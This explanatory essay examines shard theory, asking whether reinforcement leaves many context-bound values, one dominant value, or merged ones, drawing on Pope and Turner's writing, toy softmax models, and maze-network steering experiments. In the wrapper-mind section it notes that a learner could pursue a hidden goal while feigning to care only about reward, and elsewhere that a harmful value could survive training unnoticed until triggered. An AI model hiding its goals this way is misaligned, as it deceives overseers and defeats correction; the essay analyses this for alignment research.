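# Whether reinforcement strengthens one dominant value shard or sustains many

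## What a value shard is and what the disagreement is about

Shard theory is an account of how learning from reward gives rise to values in people and in artificial neural networks. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, set it out in a 2022 essay. They argued that a learner trained on reward develops many separate influences on its decisions, which they call shards, rather than a single goal. Each shard comes into play in certain situations. They also argued that such a learner usually does not end up pursuing reward itself.

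The disagreement is about what happens to the shards as training goes on. They may continue to coexist. One may be reinforced more than the rest, influence behavior more and more often, and eventually determine it in situations where other shards used to. Or the shards may merge into fewer, broader values.

### How reinforcement forms a shard

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, sometimes receives a reward, and then changes so that whatever led up to the reward becomes more likely to happen again. This change, called reinforcement, alters the connections between neurons in a brain or the parameters of an artificial network, which are the numbers that determine how the network responds to an input. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written as a probability for each available action. Because a reward doesn't identify its cause, the learning process also needs a way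 to select which of the preceding computations to strengthen. Researchers call this credit assignment.

Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby learning to seek juice. A newborn moves more or less at random and eventually gets juice in its mouth. The sugar activates innate reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that ran just before, something like "juice pouch in front of me, so reach for it". These computations are then more likely to run the next time a pouch is in view, and if they lead to juice again, they are strengthened further. After enough repetitions the baby has a juice shard, which is learned processing that steers it towards juice when there is a prospect of getting some and does little otherwise. Pope and Turner define a shard as a set of computations that become active in particular contexts and trace back to similar past reinforcement events.

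David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the research programme, follows the same process with a lollipop and adds a guess about credit assignment. The older parts of the brain cannot recognise anything as complicated as a plan, so they probably follow a crude rule of strengthening whatever started running in the last thirty seconds. If the baby's crying brought the lollipop into view, the rule strengthens the crying along with the reaching, and the two link into a longer routine. The rule also strengthens stray twitches, which mostly fade because they do not reliably lead to another lollipop. But anything the learner can represent that goes along with the reward, and brings in a little more of it, keeps some strength. A young learner therefore picks up many shards. Shard theorists agree on this much but disagree about what happens next.

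In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about risks from advanced AI, Pope described shards as "contextually-activated decision influences". He counted a person's current train of thought as part of the context, along with what is in view. The host, Daniel Filan, brought up people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they would eat them. Pope replied that this is a strange thing to do for anyone who has one fixed ranking of biscuits against fitness. It makes sense if a concern for fitness is active while the person plans the week and a taste for Oreos becomes active when they see one. Pope also compared reward to a chisel, which shapes values without being their object. The juice shard, for example, steers towards juice rather than the firing of the reward circuitry.

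Several shards are often active at once, and something has to settle what the learner does. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding. When the baby sees juice, the juice shard influences the baby's planning in whatever way has made juice-getting plans more likely in the past, for instance by bringing up a memory of drinking. At the same time, a play shard may favour a plan that ends with a toy. "Bid" is a metaphor, and shard theory does not specify what form the bids take or how they combine.

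*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) gives one concrete possibility for artificial networks. Each shard is a circuit, and its activation depends on how closely the present state resembles states that led to reward before. The circuits then compete through a function such as the softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one. With activations b₁ to bₙ, shard i receives the share

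exp(bᵢ) / (exp(b₁) + exp(b₂) + … + exp(bₙ)).

In this model, a shard can lose influence even if its own activation stays the same. Suppose the toy shard has an activation of 1 and the juice shard an activation of 2, which gives them about 27 and 73 per cent of control. If reinforcement raises the juice shard's activation to 3, the toy shard's share falls to about 12 per cent.

### What dominance can mean

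A person might value both work and friendship. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of Pope and Turner's essay, describes how the friendship shard would grow. When a friend smiles, the person's reward centre responds, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet up or tell a joke. The work shard could grow the same way, from praise and finished tasks. Someone might then remark that work dominates this person's life.

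The remark may be about frequency, meaning that the work shard determines most of what she does. That could be true simply because she spends sixty hours a week at the office. On Saturdays she sees her friends and doesn't think about work, and her friendship shard determines what she does exactly as it did ten years ago.

It may instead be about breadth, the number of contexts in which the work shard is active. Suppose she has only a part-time job but thinks about it everywhere. She glances at her phone at dinner, on the beach and at a friend's wedding, but she doesn't leave. The work shard has a small influence in nearly every context but determines little of what she does.

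Or the speaker may mean that her friendship shard has weakened. Her friends moved away, and after years without the rewards of their company, she no longer feels like answering when one of them calls. Her work shard need not have grown stronger as a result. She works the same hours as before and spends her free evenings watching television.

It is also hard to tell whether a shard has weakened or is just unused. While her friends live abroad, she makes few decisions out of friendship in either case. Even a detailed record of her behaviour in those years couldn't distinguish the two, but seeing whether she cancels her meetings when an old friend turns up would.

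The same difficulty arises with language models. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* describes a model as containing several characters, one of whom, Larry, is rude. Training the model to imitate polite examples makes rude answers rarer but does not necessarily erase Larry, and a suitable prompt might bring him back. This is an intuition about training on examples, and reinforcement may not work the same way. But it does mean that counting rude answers after training isn't enough to show whether the disposition behind them is gone.

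A shard is dominant in the full sense only if it determines most actions, in most contexts, while the other shards lose influence. Whether these conditions tend to occur together depends a good deal on transfer, the effect that reinforcing a behaviour in one context has on the same behaviour in another. Suppose a woman is often praised for diligence at the office. If the praise also makes her more diligent at home, a diligence shard that often guides her actions at work will come to do so in other contexts, and will start to compete with her friendship shard on weekends. If there is little transfer, the friendship shard will keep its influence on weekends however much praise she gets at work.

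### The three answers and why they matter for AI

The first answer is that many shards persist, each keeping control in the contexts where it formed and sharing control where contexts overlap. A mature set of values would then resemble what Pope described to AXRP as "negotiated coalitions". The second is that one shard wins, because a shard that acts more earns more reinforcement and therefore acts more again. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" in its simulations of much simpler learners. The third is that shards merge. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* tentatively suggests that this happens because circuits that activate one another become active together so regularly that they end up working as one.

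More than one of these could be true of the same mind. The baby may soon use only the faster of two ways of asking for juice, while its interests in juice and in toys both last for years. One shard would then win within a context, while several coexist across contexts. Shard theorists also make an exception for agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically across contexts instead of only reacting to a cue. Udell's *Shard Theory* predicts that these will get around smaller, reflex-like shards wherever the two conflict.

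The question matters for AI because developers use reinforcement to shape their models, and the rewards only imperfectly capture what they want, so models will probably learn some wrong values. Udell sees hope in coexisting shards. If training instils a few human values beside many alien ones, bargaining among the shards can still steer some of what the system does to people's benefit, and even a small share of what a very powerful system brings about might be worth a great deal. Shards could also check one another's growth. In Udell's human example, a student turns down the most prestigious law school on offer for fear that it would strengthen a selfish streak.

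If one shard becomes dominant, this kind of partial success is impossible, and the outcome depends on which shard it is. A developer who had instilled nine good values and one bad one could still end up with a system controlled by the bad one. If the shards merged, the outcome would fall somewhere in between, depending on which shards merged and in what proportions.

Even if good and bad values coexist in a model, a good value can restrain a bad one only if it is active when the model makes a dangerous decision. A concern for honesty that a model acquired while answering customers' questions may have no influence when the same model manages a company's accounts. And if shards are hard to dislodge, a harmful one formed early in training might survive all the later training meant to remove it and go unnoticed until the right context activated it.

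### Strategies and traits as stand-ins

Shard theory has no accepted formal definition of a shard. Pope and Turner's wording explains the idea well enough, but a researcher with a trained network cannot use it to identify which computations belong to a given shard, or to count the shards. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* concludes that the theory does not yet make enough concrete, formalised predictions to count as a theory of how values form in artificial learners.

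Research on a maze-solving network illustrates the gap. As Pope recounted on AXRP, the network learned to navigate mazes in which the cheese always lay towards the upper right. When experimenters moved the cheese, the network often went to the upper right anyway. Turner's group later found that two influences guide the network, which heads for the cheese when the cheese is near and for the upper right when it is not. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* placed cheese at chosen spots in empty mazes to find out how far the cheese's influence extends. The context in which the cheese influences the network can therefore be measured in squares, but according to the same study, the mechanistic definition of a shard "remains an open question".

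Shards are also hard to count. People both come up with plans and judge them, and Filan asked Pope whether the same shard could take part in both. Pope declined to choose because he saw no evidence favouring one way of dividing things up over another. Udell treats a typical shard as a chain of many smaller "subshards". Without a rule for where one shard ends and the next begins, one researcher may call something a lasting coalition and another may call the same thing a merger, without disagreeing about any fact.

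One proposal is to identify shards from the changes that reinforcement makes to a network's parameters, but experimenters mostly track things they can observe directly, such as strategies and traits. A strategy is a recognisable way of solving a task. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model that can complete a coding task while feeling happy or distressed, for the same reward, and asks which of the two training will favour. A trait is any measurable property of a model's outputs whose frequency researchers can follow through training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

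Neither of these is a shard, and treating them as shards can mislead. Suppose the happy manner rises from 60 to 99 per cent of a model's coding answers. This figure measures only how often the manner appears in coding tasks, not in conversations about cooking, for example. It does not show that a single shard has taken over, because several shards might favour the same cheerful tone. The distressed manner may have gone, or a different prompt may still produce it.

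The choice of stand-in can also bias the result. Two strategies for one task compete because the model can use only one at a time, so each use of one is a missed chance to reinforce the other. Work and friendship mostly do not compete in this way. An experiment on rival strategies may therefore find a winner where two shards with separate contexts would both have survived. With agentic shards, the experiment can instead understate the competition. The student who refuses the law school is choosing which of several values will be reinforced in future, while a coding style, as far as anyone knows, has no such influence on later reinforcement. Strategies that coexist through a whole training run are therefore weak evidence that agentic shards would do the same.

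## The view that many shards persist side by side

Pope, Turner and Udell expect a trained mind to keep many shards, mainly because a reward strengthens only the computations that were running around the time it arrived, and different computations lead to reward in different situations. Each shard should therefore keep control of the situations where it is the one reinforced, no matter how much another shard is strengthened elsewhere.

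### Why reinforcement might stay within its context

According to *Shard Theory*, reinforcing a computation makes it more likely to run only when the inputs that trigger it are present. The update after the baby gets a lollipop therefore has little effect on how the baby responds to a blanket or a voice.

Udell observes that learners face tasks that are blended together and in constantly changing arrangements. A child can get a lollipop in a shop by pleading, but pleading achieves nothing in an empty kitchen, where climbing on a chair works better. No simple routine earns reward everywhere, so experience keeps strengthening different routines.

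Suppose reinforcement changes a shard's activation only in the context where it occurs, and a child has a juice shard and a toy shard that divide control by the softmax rule. In the kitchen the juice shard has an activation of 2 and the toy shard 1, and in the playroom these values are reversed. Each shard then has about 73 per cent of control in its own room. Many servings of juice raise the juice shard's activation in the kitchen to 5, which increases its share there to 98 per cent. If the child spends nine tenths of the day in the kitchen, the juice shard now determines about 91 per cent of what the child does. The toy shard still has its 73 per cent share in the playroom, although it has lost nearly all its influence in the kitchen.

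The result changes if some of the reinforcement carries over between rooms. If a fifth of every gain in the kitchen also appears in the playroom, the same training raises the juice shard's share in the playroom from 27 to 40 per cent, and twice as much training raises it to 55. Play may reinforce the toy shard enough to prevent this. The toy shard's survival depends on whether play strengthens it faster than the carry-over strengthens the juice shard.

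Shard theorists allow that the effects of reinforcement can carry over. In CHAI's summary, credit assignment both strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led to a reward. Udell notes that shards are parts of one network and may either share the circuits that detect things in the world or each have their own. When two shards share a circuit, reinforcing one can change the other.

*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* addresses why behaviour would split into shards by distinguishing direct from amortised inference. In direct inference, a system works out each choice afresh, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. In amortised inference, it uses a response learned earlier, as a driver does when braking at a red light. Policy-gradient training produces amortised responses, and the essay interprets shards as cached behaviours. A system that worked everything out afresh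 could apply one objective everywhere, whereas cached responses for kitchens and for playrooms can serve different ends. But a network might also store one general rule, and the essay tentatively treats shard theory's claim here as an empirical one about what large networks learn to represent.

The learner's own choices can also preserve shards, as when the student turns down the law school. Udell similarly explains that most people avoid heroin because they foresee a craving that would crowd out everything else they care about. Avoidance is less reliable once a shard is strong. Udell describes people who alternate between binge drinking and carefully staying away from the bar, because the drinking shard takes over again when a drink is in front of them. Such avoidance requires foresight, so it cannot explain why shards would persist in a simple network.

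### Pope's spread of computations

Pope thinks a trained system contains a continuous spread of computations, each of which implements some value, and that shards are the regions where these computations cluster, rather than the separate, countable things described so far.

He starts from a three-layer network trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. One can describe the network as a single agent with three layers or as three agents that pass messages to one another. The training is identical either way, so it doesn't require the network to have a single set of values.

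Pope then supposes that the network earns reward for only three things: manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. Each layer handles one of them, and credit assignment is perfect, so a reward for maths changes only the maths layer. Training can put a value into a layer only by changing that layer's parameters. Rewards for maths or manipulation never change the layer that helps people, so it acquires no concern for either. The whole network's behaviour is then a consensus among parts with quite different values.

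Pope says real networks are much less tidy than this. Their parts specialise only loosely and credit assignment is very noisy, so a reward for maths also strengthens computations that mostly do something else. This produces the continuous spread. A person who reflects on their values twice and gets two different answers has therefore not necessarily made a mistake, because each answer is a sample from the same spread.

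Noise in credit assignment makes the picture more realistic but weakens the case that shards stay separate. Coexistence follows almost by definition when credit assignment is perfect, but when it is noisy, coexistence depends on where the stray reinforcement goes. If it is spread evenly, the balance among shards may hold. If most of it goes to the computations that are already most active, they will be strengthened in every context, including those where they did not contribute to the reward.

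### Why Pope doubts that shards become one objective

A capable mind might start with many shards and still organise them into one consistent objective. Decision theorists describe such a mind as maximising expected utility, which means it gives every outcome a fixed score and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. On AXRP, Filan asked whether shards could end up organised this way. They can combine in complicated ways, and a mind that learns to stop wasting resources might come very close to maximising expected utility.

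Pope said he once expected shards to make every trade that would benefit them, and even to insure one another. He now thinks this would take far too much computation. Because shards are active only in certain contexts, weighting them properly would mean predicting every context the mind will encounter and working out what each shard would favour there. The number of possibilities is probably exponential, and a mistaken forecast would produce the wrong weights. Pope had no measurements of the computation required. His argument is also stronger against a perfect merger of shards than against a rough one, which might need only a few compromises among the shards that conflict most often.

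Pope also doubts that a mind could sensibly maximise a shard's approval. He described a positive-sentiment classifier, trained on only 200 examples, that researchers used to steer a language model towards cheerful text. But searching all possible sentences for the highest score would probably turn up nonsense that exploits the classifier's errors. Pope thinks the brain's learned judgements are similar. They guide thought well enough in familiar situations, but people do not want brain surgery to convince them that everything is going fine.

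Filan then asked whether shard theory predicts that machine-learning systems will optimise for different things in different contexts. Pope said it does, or at least that a system that optimised for the same thing in every context would be useless, like a text model that turned every conversation into a discussion of a wedding party. He added that something like this had happened when a language model was over-optimised for positive sentiment. When the model could not bring a conversation round to a wedding party, it ended the document and began a new one about a wedding party.

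This example also counts against coexistence. Developers would discard such a model, but reinforcement produced it. The same score applied in every conversation, so one behaviour could earn reward everywhere, and nothing strengthened the alternatives. The argument from context depends on different situations rewarding different computations. Where they don't, the argument gives no reason to expect many shards to survive.

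Pope expects variety in ordinary training because networks seem to keep many overlapping solutions to a problem. Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of a language model usually does little damage, which suggests to him that the layers contribute partly independently. Language models also represent the same thing in several ways. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another sometimes relies on how many words the two share, even though it also represents the logical relation, and the training examples affect which it uses. However, a representation can persist in a network without influencing its decisions, and shards coexist only if several keep some control.

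Pope even suggested that people and models have no fixed goals, only rules for moving from one goal to another. His own goal at that moment was to explain himself well and avoid looking stupid, not to choose each word for its effect on the long-term future.

Filan raised a personal counterexample. Filan is vegan and orders from menus according to a conclusion reached through abstract moral thinking. Pope replied that this is unusual, and suggested that people learn to prefer symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead them to apply a moral principle in contexts far from the one where they first adopted it. If so, reflection can allow a value formed in an argument about ethics to override a taste for meat at dinner.

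### The argument from people

People are the most familiar evidence for coexistence. Udell calls them the only existing example of generally intelligent reinforcement learners. Rewards shape them for decades, and some kinds of reward come much more often than others. If the most reinforced value regularly displaced the rest, most adults would be single-minded. Instead, they still care about family, work, food and what the neighbours think. Pope adds that the more people have of any one thing, the less they care about getting more of it, so no simple pattern repeated across the universe would satisfy them.

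Reinforcement alone may not explain this variety. Pope said on AXRP that the brain has several simple reward circuits that the genome sets up, and mechanisms that direct an animal towards something it urgently lacks, such as salt. Hunger returns every day, whatever else a person has come to value. A language model trained against a single score has no comparable circuits or mechanisms.

People may also have some control over their own reinforcement. Udell admits that shard theory has no good account of how people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without new punishment. The crude credit-assignment circuitry Udell describes could not do this. If adults can partly choose which shards to strengthen, their values may last for a reason that does not apply to simpler learners.

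### The maze experiment

The maze-solving network that Pope described on AXRP came from earlier research by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives the full results of the search by Turner's group for shards inside it. The network controls a mouse that starts at the bottom left of a randomly generated maze. At each step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves the mouse one square or leaves it in place. Reaching a piece of cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

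Langosco's group trained 15 such networks, each with 3.5 million parameters, on 100,000 mazes over 200 million steps. The networks differed in where the cheese could be during training. It was always in the top-right square for the first network, anywhere in the top-right two-by-two block for the second, and so on up to a fifteen-by-fifteen block for the last. Turner's group mainly studied the fifth network.

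Only cheese earned reward, but going to the top right corner always brought the mouse near the cheese. Training could therefore have strengthened cheese-seeking, corner-seeking or both. Udell mentions a rival to shard theory in which a network learns just one such proxy, selected at random. If so, the mouse should consistently choose either the cheese or the corner once the two are in different places.

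The team ran the network in 10,000 mazes where the cheese could appear anywhere. They kept the 5,239 in which the mouse had to choose at a fork between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner, and excluded mazes where the cheese was already in the corner region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes they kept.

A network that chose at random at each fork could also produce a mixture like this, so the team checked whether the layout of the maze predicted the choice. They used three distances: from the cheese to the top-right corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, was right 82.4 per cent of the time on mazes it had not been fitted to. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was less likely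 to go for the cheese as each distance increased.

The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and without it the accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (March 2023), an earlier write-up by the same team, had already noted this effect. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner. Shard theory predicts a pattern like this, because all the cheese that had ever earned reward was near the corner.

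The straight-line distance is a more distinctive test. A mouse cannot walk through walls, so a network that had simply learned to collect reward quickly would respond only to the number of steps. Before the project began, Turner proposed checking whether straight-line distance has an effect of its own. Cheese that looks close resembles the situations in which the network earned reward, even when the path to it is long. The team found a weak effect. Leaving this distance out reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In a smaller analysis of 13 of the 15 networks, the effect was absent in three and reversed in one, while cheese-seeking decreased with the other two distances in every network.

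The remaining two networks, which had trained with the cheese in the corner square or the two-by-two block, did not pursue cheese outside the corner region. Going to the corner had almost always been enough during training, so cheese-seeking probably had little chance to be reinforced separately. The contrast supports the argument from context and shows how easily one of two possible shards can fail to form.

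### What editing the network changed

Mini and colleagues then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the team saw high values wherever the cheese was.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour through the cheese's location, the team replaced the channels' values with those from a different maze. The replacement changed the most likely move at the fork in 11 per cent of 200 cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in different places. The channels therefore carry the cheese's location and a little other information. Across all the squares of a maze, the replacement changed the action probabilities by an average of only 1.26 per cent with the cheese in a random place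 and 0.88 per cent with it in the same place, a somewhat smaller difference than Turner expected.

The team could also redirect the mouse by hand. When they changed one number in a single channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze as if the cheese were there. They measured this with the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a target, which equals 1 if the mouse is certain to go straight there. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target worked better, which suggests that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits the team did not find. With every method, targets far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to reach.

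The team used another edit to test whether cheese-seeking and corner-seeking can be separated. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector as the mouse moved, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, and adding it drew the mouse more strongly to the corner. Subtracting the first vector while adding the second produced both effects. But adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it seek the corner less.

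The team could thus suppress the mouse's pursuit of cheese and leave its pursuit of the corner intact, which is good evidence that the two behaviours rely on partly separate computations. It is less certain that the edits changed the network's goals. A reader of the March write-up asked why the team described one of the channels as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only represent where the cheese is. One reply was that a "motivation" in such a network is just the computation that moves the mouse towards wherever the cheese appears to be, so changing the apparent location changes the motivation.

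Some of the team's results fit the reader's interpretation better. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place in both mazes. Both findings suggest that the edit stops the network from detecting the cheese without changing its tendency to seek it. To find out how strong a shard is, an experimenter would have to weaken that tendency without affecting the network's ability to detect the cheese.

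*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) suggests that the same network may fail because specific channels do not work reliably in unfamiliar mazes. If so, the mouse may sometimes go to the corner because the network does not process the cheese properly, not because the network has a second goal. This is unlikely to explain everything, since adding the top-right vector sends the mouse further into the corner than it would normally go. A network could have both a corner goal and poor cheese detection.

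The network may also have more than two goals. The March write-up describes its goals as "richer" than getting cheese and going to the top right, and in some mazes the mouse ends up at neither. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* later found that the cheese's proximity has the most influence in the network's later layers, particularly the one just before the output that estimates future reward. This finding helps locate the effect of context but doesn't show how many goals there are.

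### A snapshot of a finished network

If the network does have two context-dependent goals, the study shows that one network can contain both when training ends. Mini and colleagues analysed only the finished network, not checkpoints saved during training, so their results don't show whether the balance between the goals was changing. The mouse could have reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the test mazes whether cheese-seeking was gaining on corner-seeking, losing to it or holding steady.

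The two goals also had not really competed, because in training both led the mouse to the top right. Training continued until the mouse reached the cheese in almost every episode, and by then little difference in reward remained to favour one goal over the other. Policy-gradient methods strengthen actions that earn more than average, so they would have done little to remove either goal. The network may have kept both only because training never put them in conflict.

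Researchers have since built mazes that could separate the goals during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a new version of the cheese task, the basic idea of which it traces to Hubinger in 2019. One of its procedures puts the cheese in a random place with a chosen probability and otherwise in the corner, so an experimenter can control how often going to the corner is enough to reach the cheese.

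*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward is 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other move. Some mazes also contain a distractor, an object of another colour and shape that has no effect on reward. An agent rewarded for reaching red crosses could learn to seek red things, crosses or both. If a later stage of training rewarded only blue crosses, comparing checkpoints could show whether the tendency to seek red things disappeared or just stopped affecting behaviour in the new mazes.

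## The view that one shard comes to dominate

Shard theory itself predicts a kind of dominance. In 2022 the researcher Lawrence Chan condensed the theory into nine theses, which *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* later listed to examine how they had held up. The fifth, "Agentic shards will seize power," holds that reflex-like shards gradually lose their influence over what the agent does.

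### How one shard can starve another

Suppose a man has a candy shard and a health shard. The candy shard is little more than a reflex. When he stands in front of a shelf of sweets, it makes him buy some, and the sugar reinforces it. The health shard is also active when he plans his walk home, and it steers him down a street with no candy shop. He never sees the sweets, so the candy shard stays inactive and isn't reinforced. The health shard keeps gaining strength, perhaps from compliments or from how well he feels after the walk. In the same way, a work shard could get him to his desk before he notices his game console, so that his taste for video games isn't reinforced.

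The health shard could prevail even if it were the weaker of the two, because it has foresight. The candy shard might win every time the man is inside the shop, but it is inactive when he chooses his route, so it cannot steer him toward the shop.

A toy model based on the softmax rule shows how far this could go. The two shards start with equal scores, called logits, so each has a 50 per cent share of control. Reinforcement then raises the health shard's logit and leaves the candy shard's where it was. When the gap between them is d, the candy shard's share is

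1 / (1 + exp(d)).

The candy shard's share of choices is 27 per cent at a gap of 1, 4.7 per cent at a gap of 3, and 0.7 per cent, or about one choice in 150, at a gap of 5. Once the gap is large, each further point removes nearly two thirds of the remaining share, but the share never reaches zero.

### What the toy model assumes

The model puts both shards in the same context, but the candy shop story has two contexts: the street, where the man chooses his route, and the counter, where he buys sweets. Suppose that at the counter the candy shard's logit is 2 points higher than the health shard's, which gives him an 88 per cent chance of buying candy. If he used to go in 100 times a year, he bought candy on about 88 of those visits. Now he goes in only twice a year, when his niece drags him there, but his chance of buying candy on each visit is still 88 per cent. The candy shard determines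 far less of what he does, yet at the counter it is as strong as ever. Udell's binge drinkers are in the same position. The candy shard would weaken at the counter only if some of the health shard's gains elsewhere transferred to the shop.

The health shard must also control which contexts come up. The man can choose his street, but he cannot avoid every birthday party. A language model in training usually has even less choice, because its developers select the tasks. If they keep supplying coding problems, a shard that helps with coding will keep being reinforced, whatever the other shards favour. The model can still affect what happens within a task, for example by settling on one approach before considering another. Starvation is therefore more plausible in a system that chooses its own activities and keeps learning from them than in one that works through a fixed list of problems.

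Another assumption is that the winner's logit keeps rising at a steady rate. If every thousand rewards add one point, the candy shard falls to 0.7 per cent after five thousand. If instead the first thousand add one point, the next thousand half a point, the next a quarter, and so on, the gap approaches 2 but never exceeds it, so the candy shard keeps at least 12 per cent. The learning rule determines whether the gains shrink in this way.

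Finally, the candy shard's share shrinks in the model only because a competitor's logit grows, not because the shard goes without reinforcement. In a context where the health shard is inactive, years without candy would not weaken the candy shard. Regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage needless complexity in a network, could weaken it. One common form, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. If an unused shard's logit shrank by 1 per cent per update, it would halve in 69 updates. However, a shard's circuits usually have other uses. The circuits that recognise a candy wrapper probably help to recognise other wrappers too, and reinforcement for those uses would maintain them.

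An early lead can also become permanent without any planning. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement method, keeps an estimate of the future reward each action will bring. For example, a learner might face two doors, with a reward of 1 behind one and 10 behind the other. Both estimates start at zero, and the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, choosing at random when there is a tie. If it opens the door with the smaller reward first, its estimate for that door rises above zero and it never tries the other.

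Practical training methods reduce this problem by making learners try alternatives. Pretraining on large amounts of human text also gives a model many behaviours to start from. These methods work less well when an agent recognises an alternative and deliberately avoids it, as the man does with the candy shop.

### Whether varied training selects one value

Other arguments for dominance come from outside shard theory. According to these arguments, whatever value follows reward most closely comes to dominate, rather than the shard that plans ahead, which dominates in the candy story.

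If the developers of the maze-solving network, for example, had scattered the cheese over the whole maze, going to the corner would often have earned no reward, and training would have favoured heading for the cheese. Each new kind of task breaks more coincidental links like the one between the corner and reward. A system trained on enough kinds of task might be left with only one pursuit that earns reward in all of them, which is the pursuit of reward itself or something almost indistinguishable from it.

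Research on classifiers offers some support for this view. A network trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. Researchers can often remove such a false cue by balancing the examples and retraining. But a classifier gives one answer to each picture, and removing a false cue from it is very different from reducing an agent's many values to one.

Turner distrusts arguments that move straight from what training favours to what it will produce. In one of Turner's examples, wolves with sniper rifles would outcompete other wolves, but evolution won't arm them because no series of mutations leads to rifles. Reinforcement has a similar limit because it can strengthen only what the learner has done. Turner also imagines a glitch in the video game StarCraft that is worth a million points and takes a sequence of 300 precise actions to trigger. A program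 that used the glitch would outscore any other, but no program is likely to stumble on it.

Past rewards are also consistent with many possible values. An AI rewarded for winning people's approval may have learned to seek approval, but it may equally have learned to seek approval until next year and something else afterwards, since both would have earned the same rewards so far. Turner's rough guesses were a 2 to 5 per cent chance that trained agents will decide mainly by something very close to reward, and about a 60 per cent chance that they will value reward at least somewhat for its own sake. The larger estimate describes coexistence, with reward as one concern among several.

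Turner's wolf example is a good reply to the claim that training must produce a perfect reward-maximiser, but it is a weaker reply when the competing behaviours already exist. The maze network already showed both behaviours, so training with the cheese scattered could have favoured one over the other. Varied tasks can therefore weaken a shard that lowers the learner's reward. The same reasoning doesn't apply to shards that leave reward unchanged, and a learner could keep many of those.

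### The argument for wrapper-minds

A more ambitious argument holds that training pushes any sufficiently capable learner towards a single fixed goal. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned this assumption about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022). Writers on both sides call a mind with such a goal a wrapper-mind. It may have many skills, such as guessing what people are thinking, but one final goal is wrapped around them all. The goal controls the skills, but nothing the system learns through them can change the goal.

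The case for wrapper-minds starts from the premise that training changes a learner when it earns less reward than it could, and that these changes tend to shrink as the learner improves. In a simple setting, fixed habits are enough, just as a calculator can add correctly without having a goal. But a learner that constantly meets unfamiliar situations, and has too little memory to store a habit for each, needs a way to invent new habits as it goes. On this view, training will shape whatever invents the habits so that it serves reward, because habits that served anything else would sooner or later earn less. The part that invents habits would also rank above the ordinary shards, since it would have to replace them when circumstances changed.

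In the next step of the argument, the other values disappear. During training, the learner will sometimes have few resources or little chance of success, and whatever it then spends on another value reduces its reward. Training would therefore weaken each of these values in proportion to how much it distracts the learner. Defenders of the argument accept that shards are a real stage in an agent's development and that the process may stop partway, as they believe it did in people.

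One objection is that a learner can earn full reward without caring about what is rewarded. If it understands its training, it can pursue some other goal by pretending to care only about what is rewarded, and training wouldn't change it either. The objection is sound, but it mostly affects which goal comes to dominate, because a learner that hides its goal may still have only one.

A second objection is that several shards could together earn full reward. If they win every chess game and cross every room that occurs in training, training has nothing left to correct, and no single shard needs to take over. Defenders of the dominance view answer that the shards' combined behaviour will fall short in some situation, but this supports their view only if that situation occurs during training. And if they call training "varied enough" only when it has produced a single-minded pursuer of reward,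 their claim becomes true by definition.

The critics also doubt that the part which invents habits must be in charge. Shards could use it in unfamiliar situations without it determining which shards remain. Evolution gives this some support. Selection for reproduction over a very long time gave people a general ability to plan, but they use it for music and mountaineering as well as for raising children. Defenders reply that evolution had most of human history to shape this ability, and that training would similarly have time to bring an AI's planning closer to reward. The human case shows that this process can remain unfinished, but not how far it would go in an AI.

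### Consistency without a single winner

Human values can also change as people learn. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) describes a person who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses, a topic in physics, at thirty. A wrapper-mind would still use its adult abilities to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

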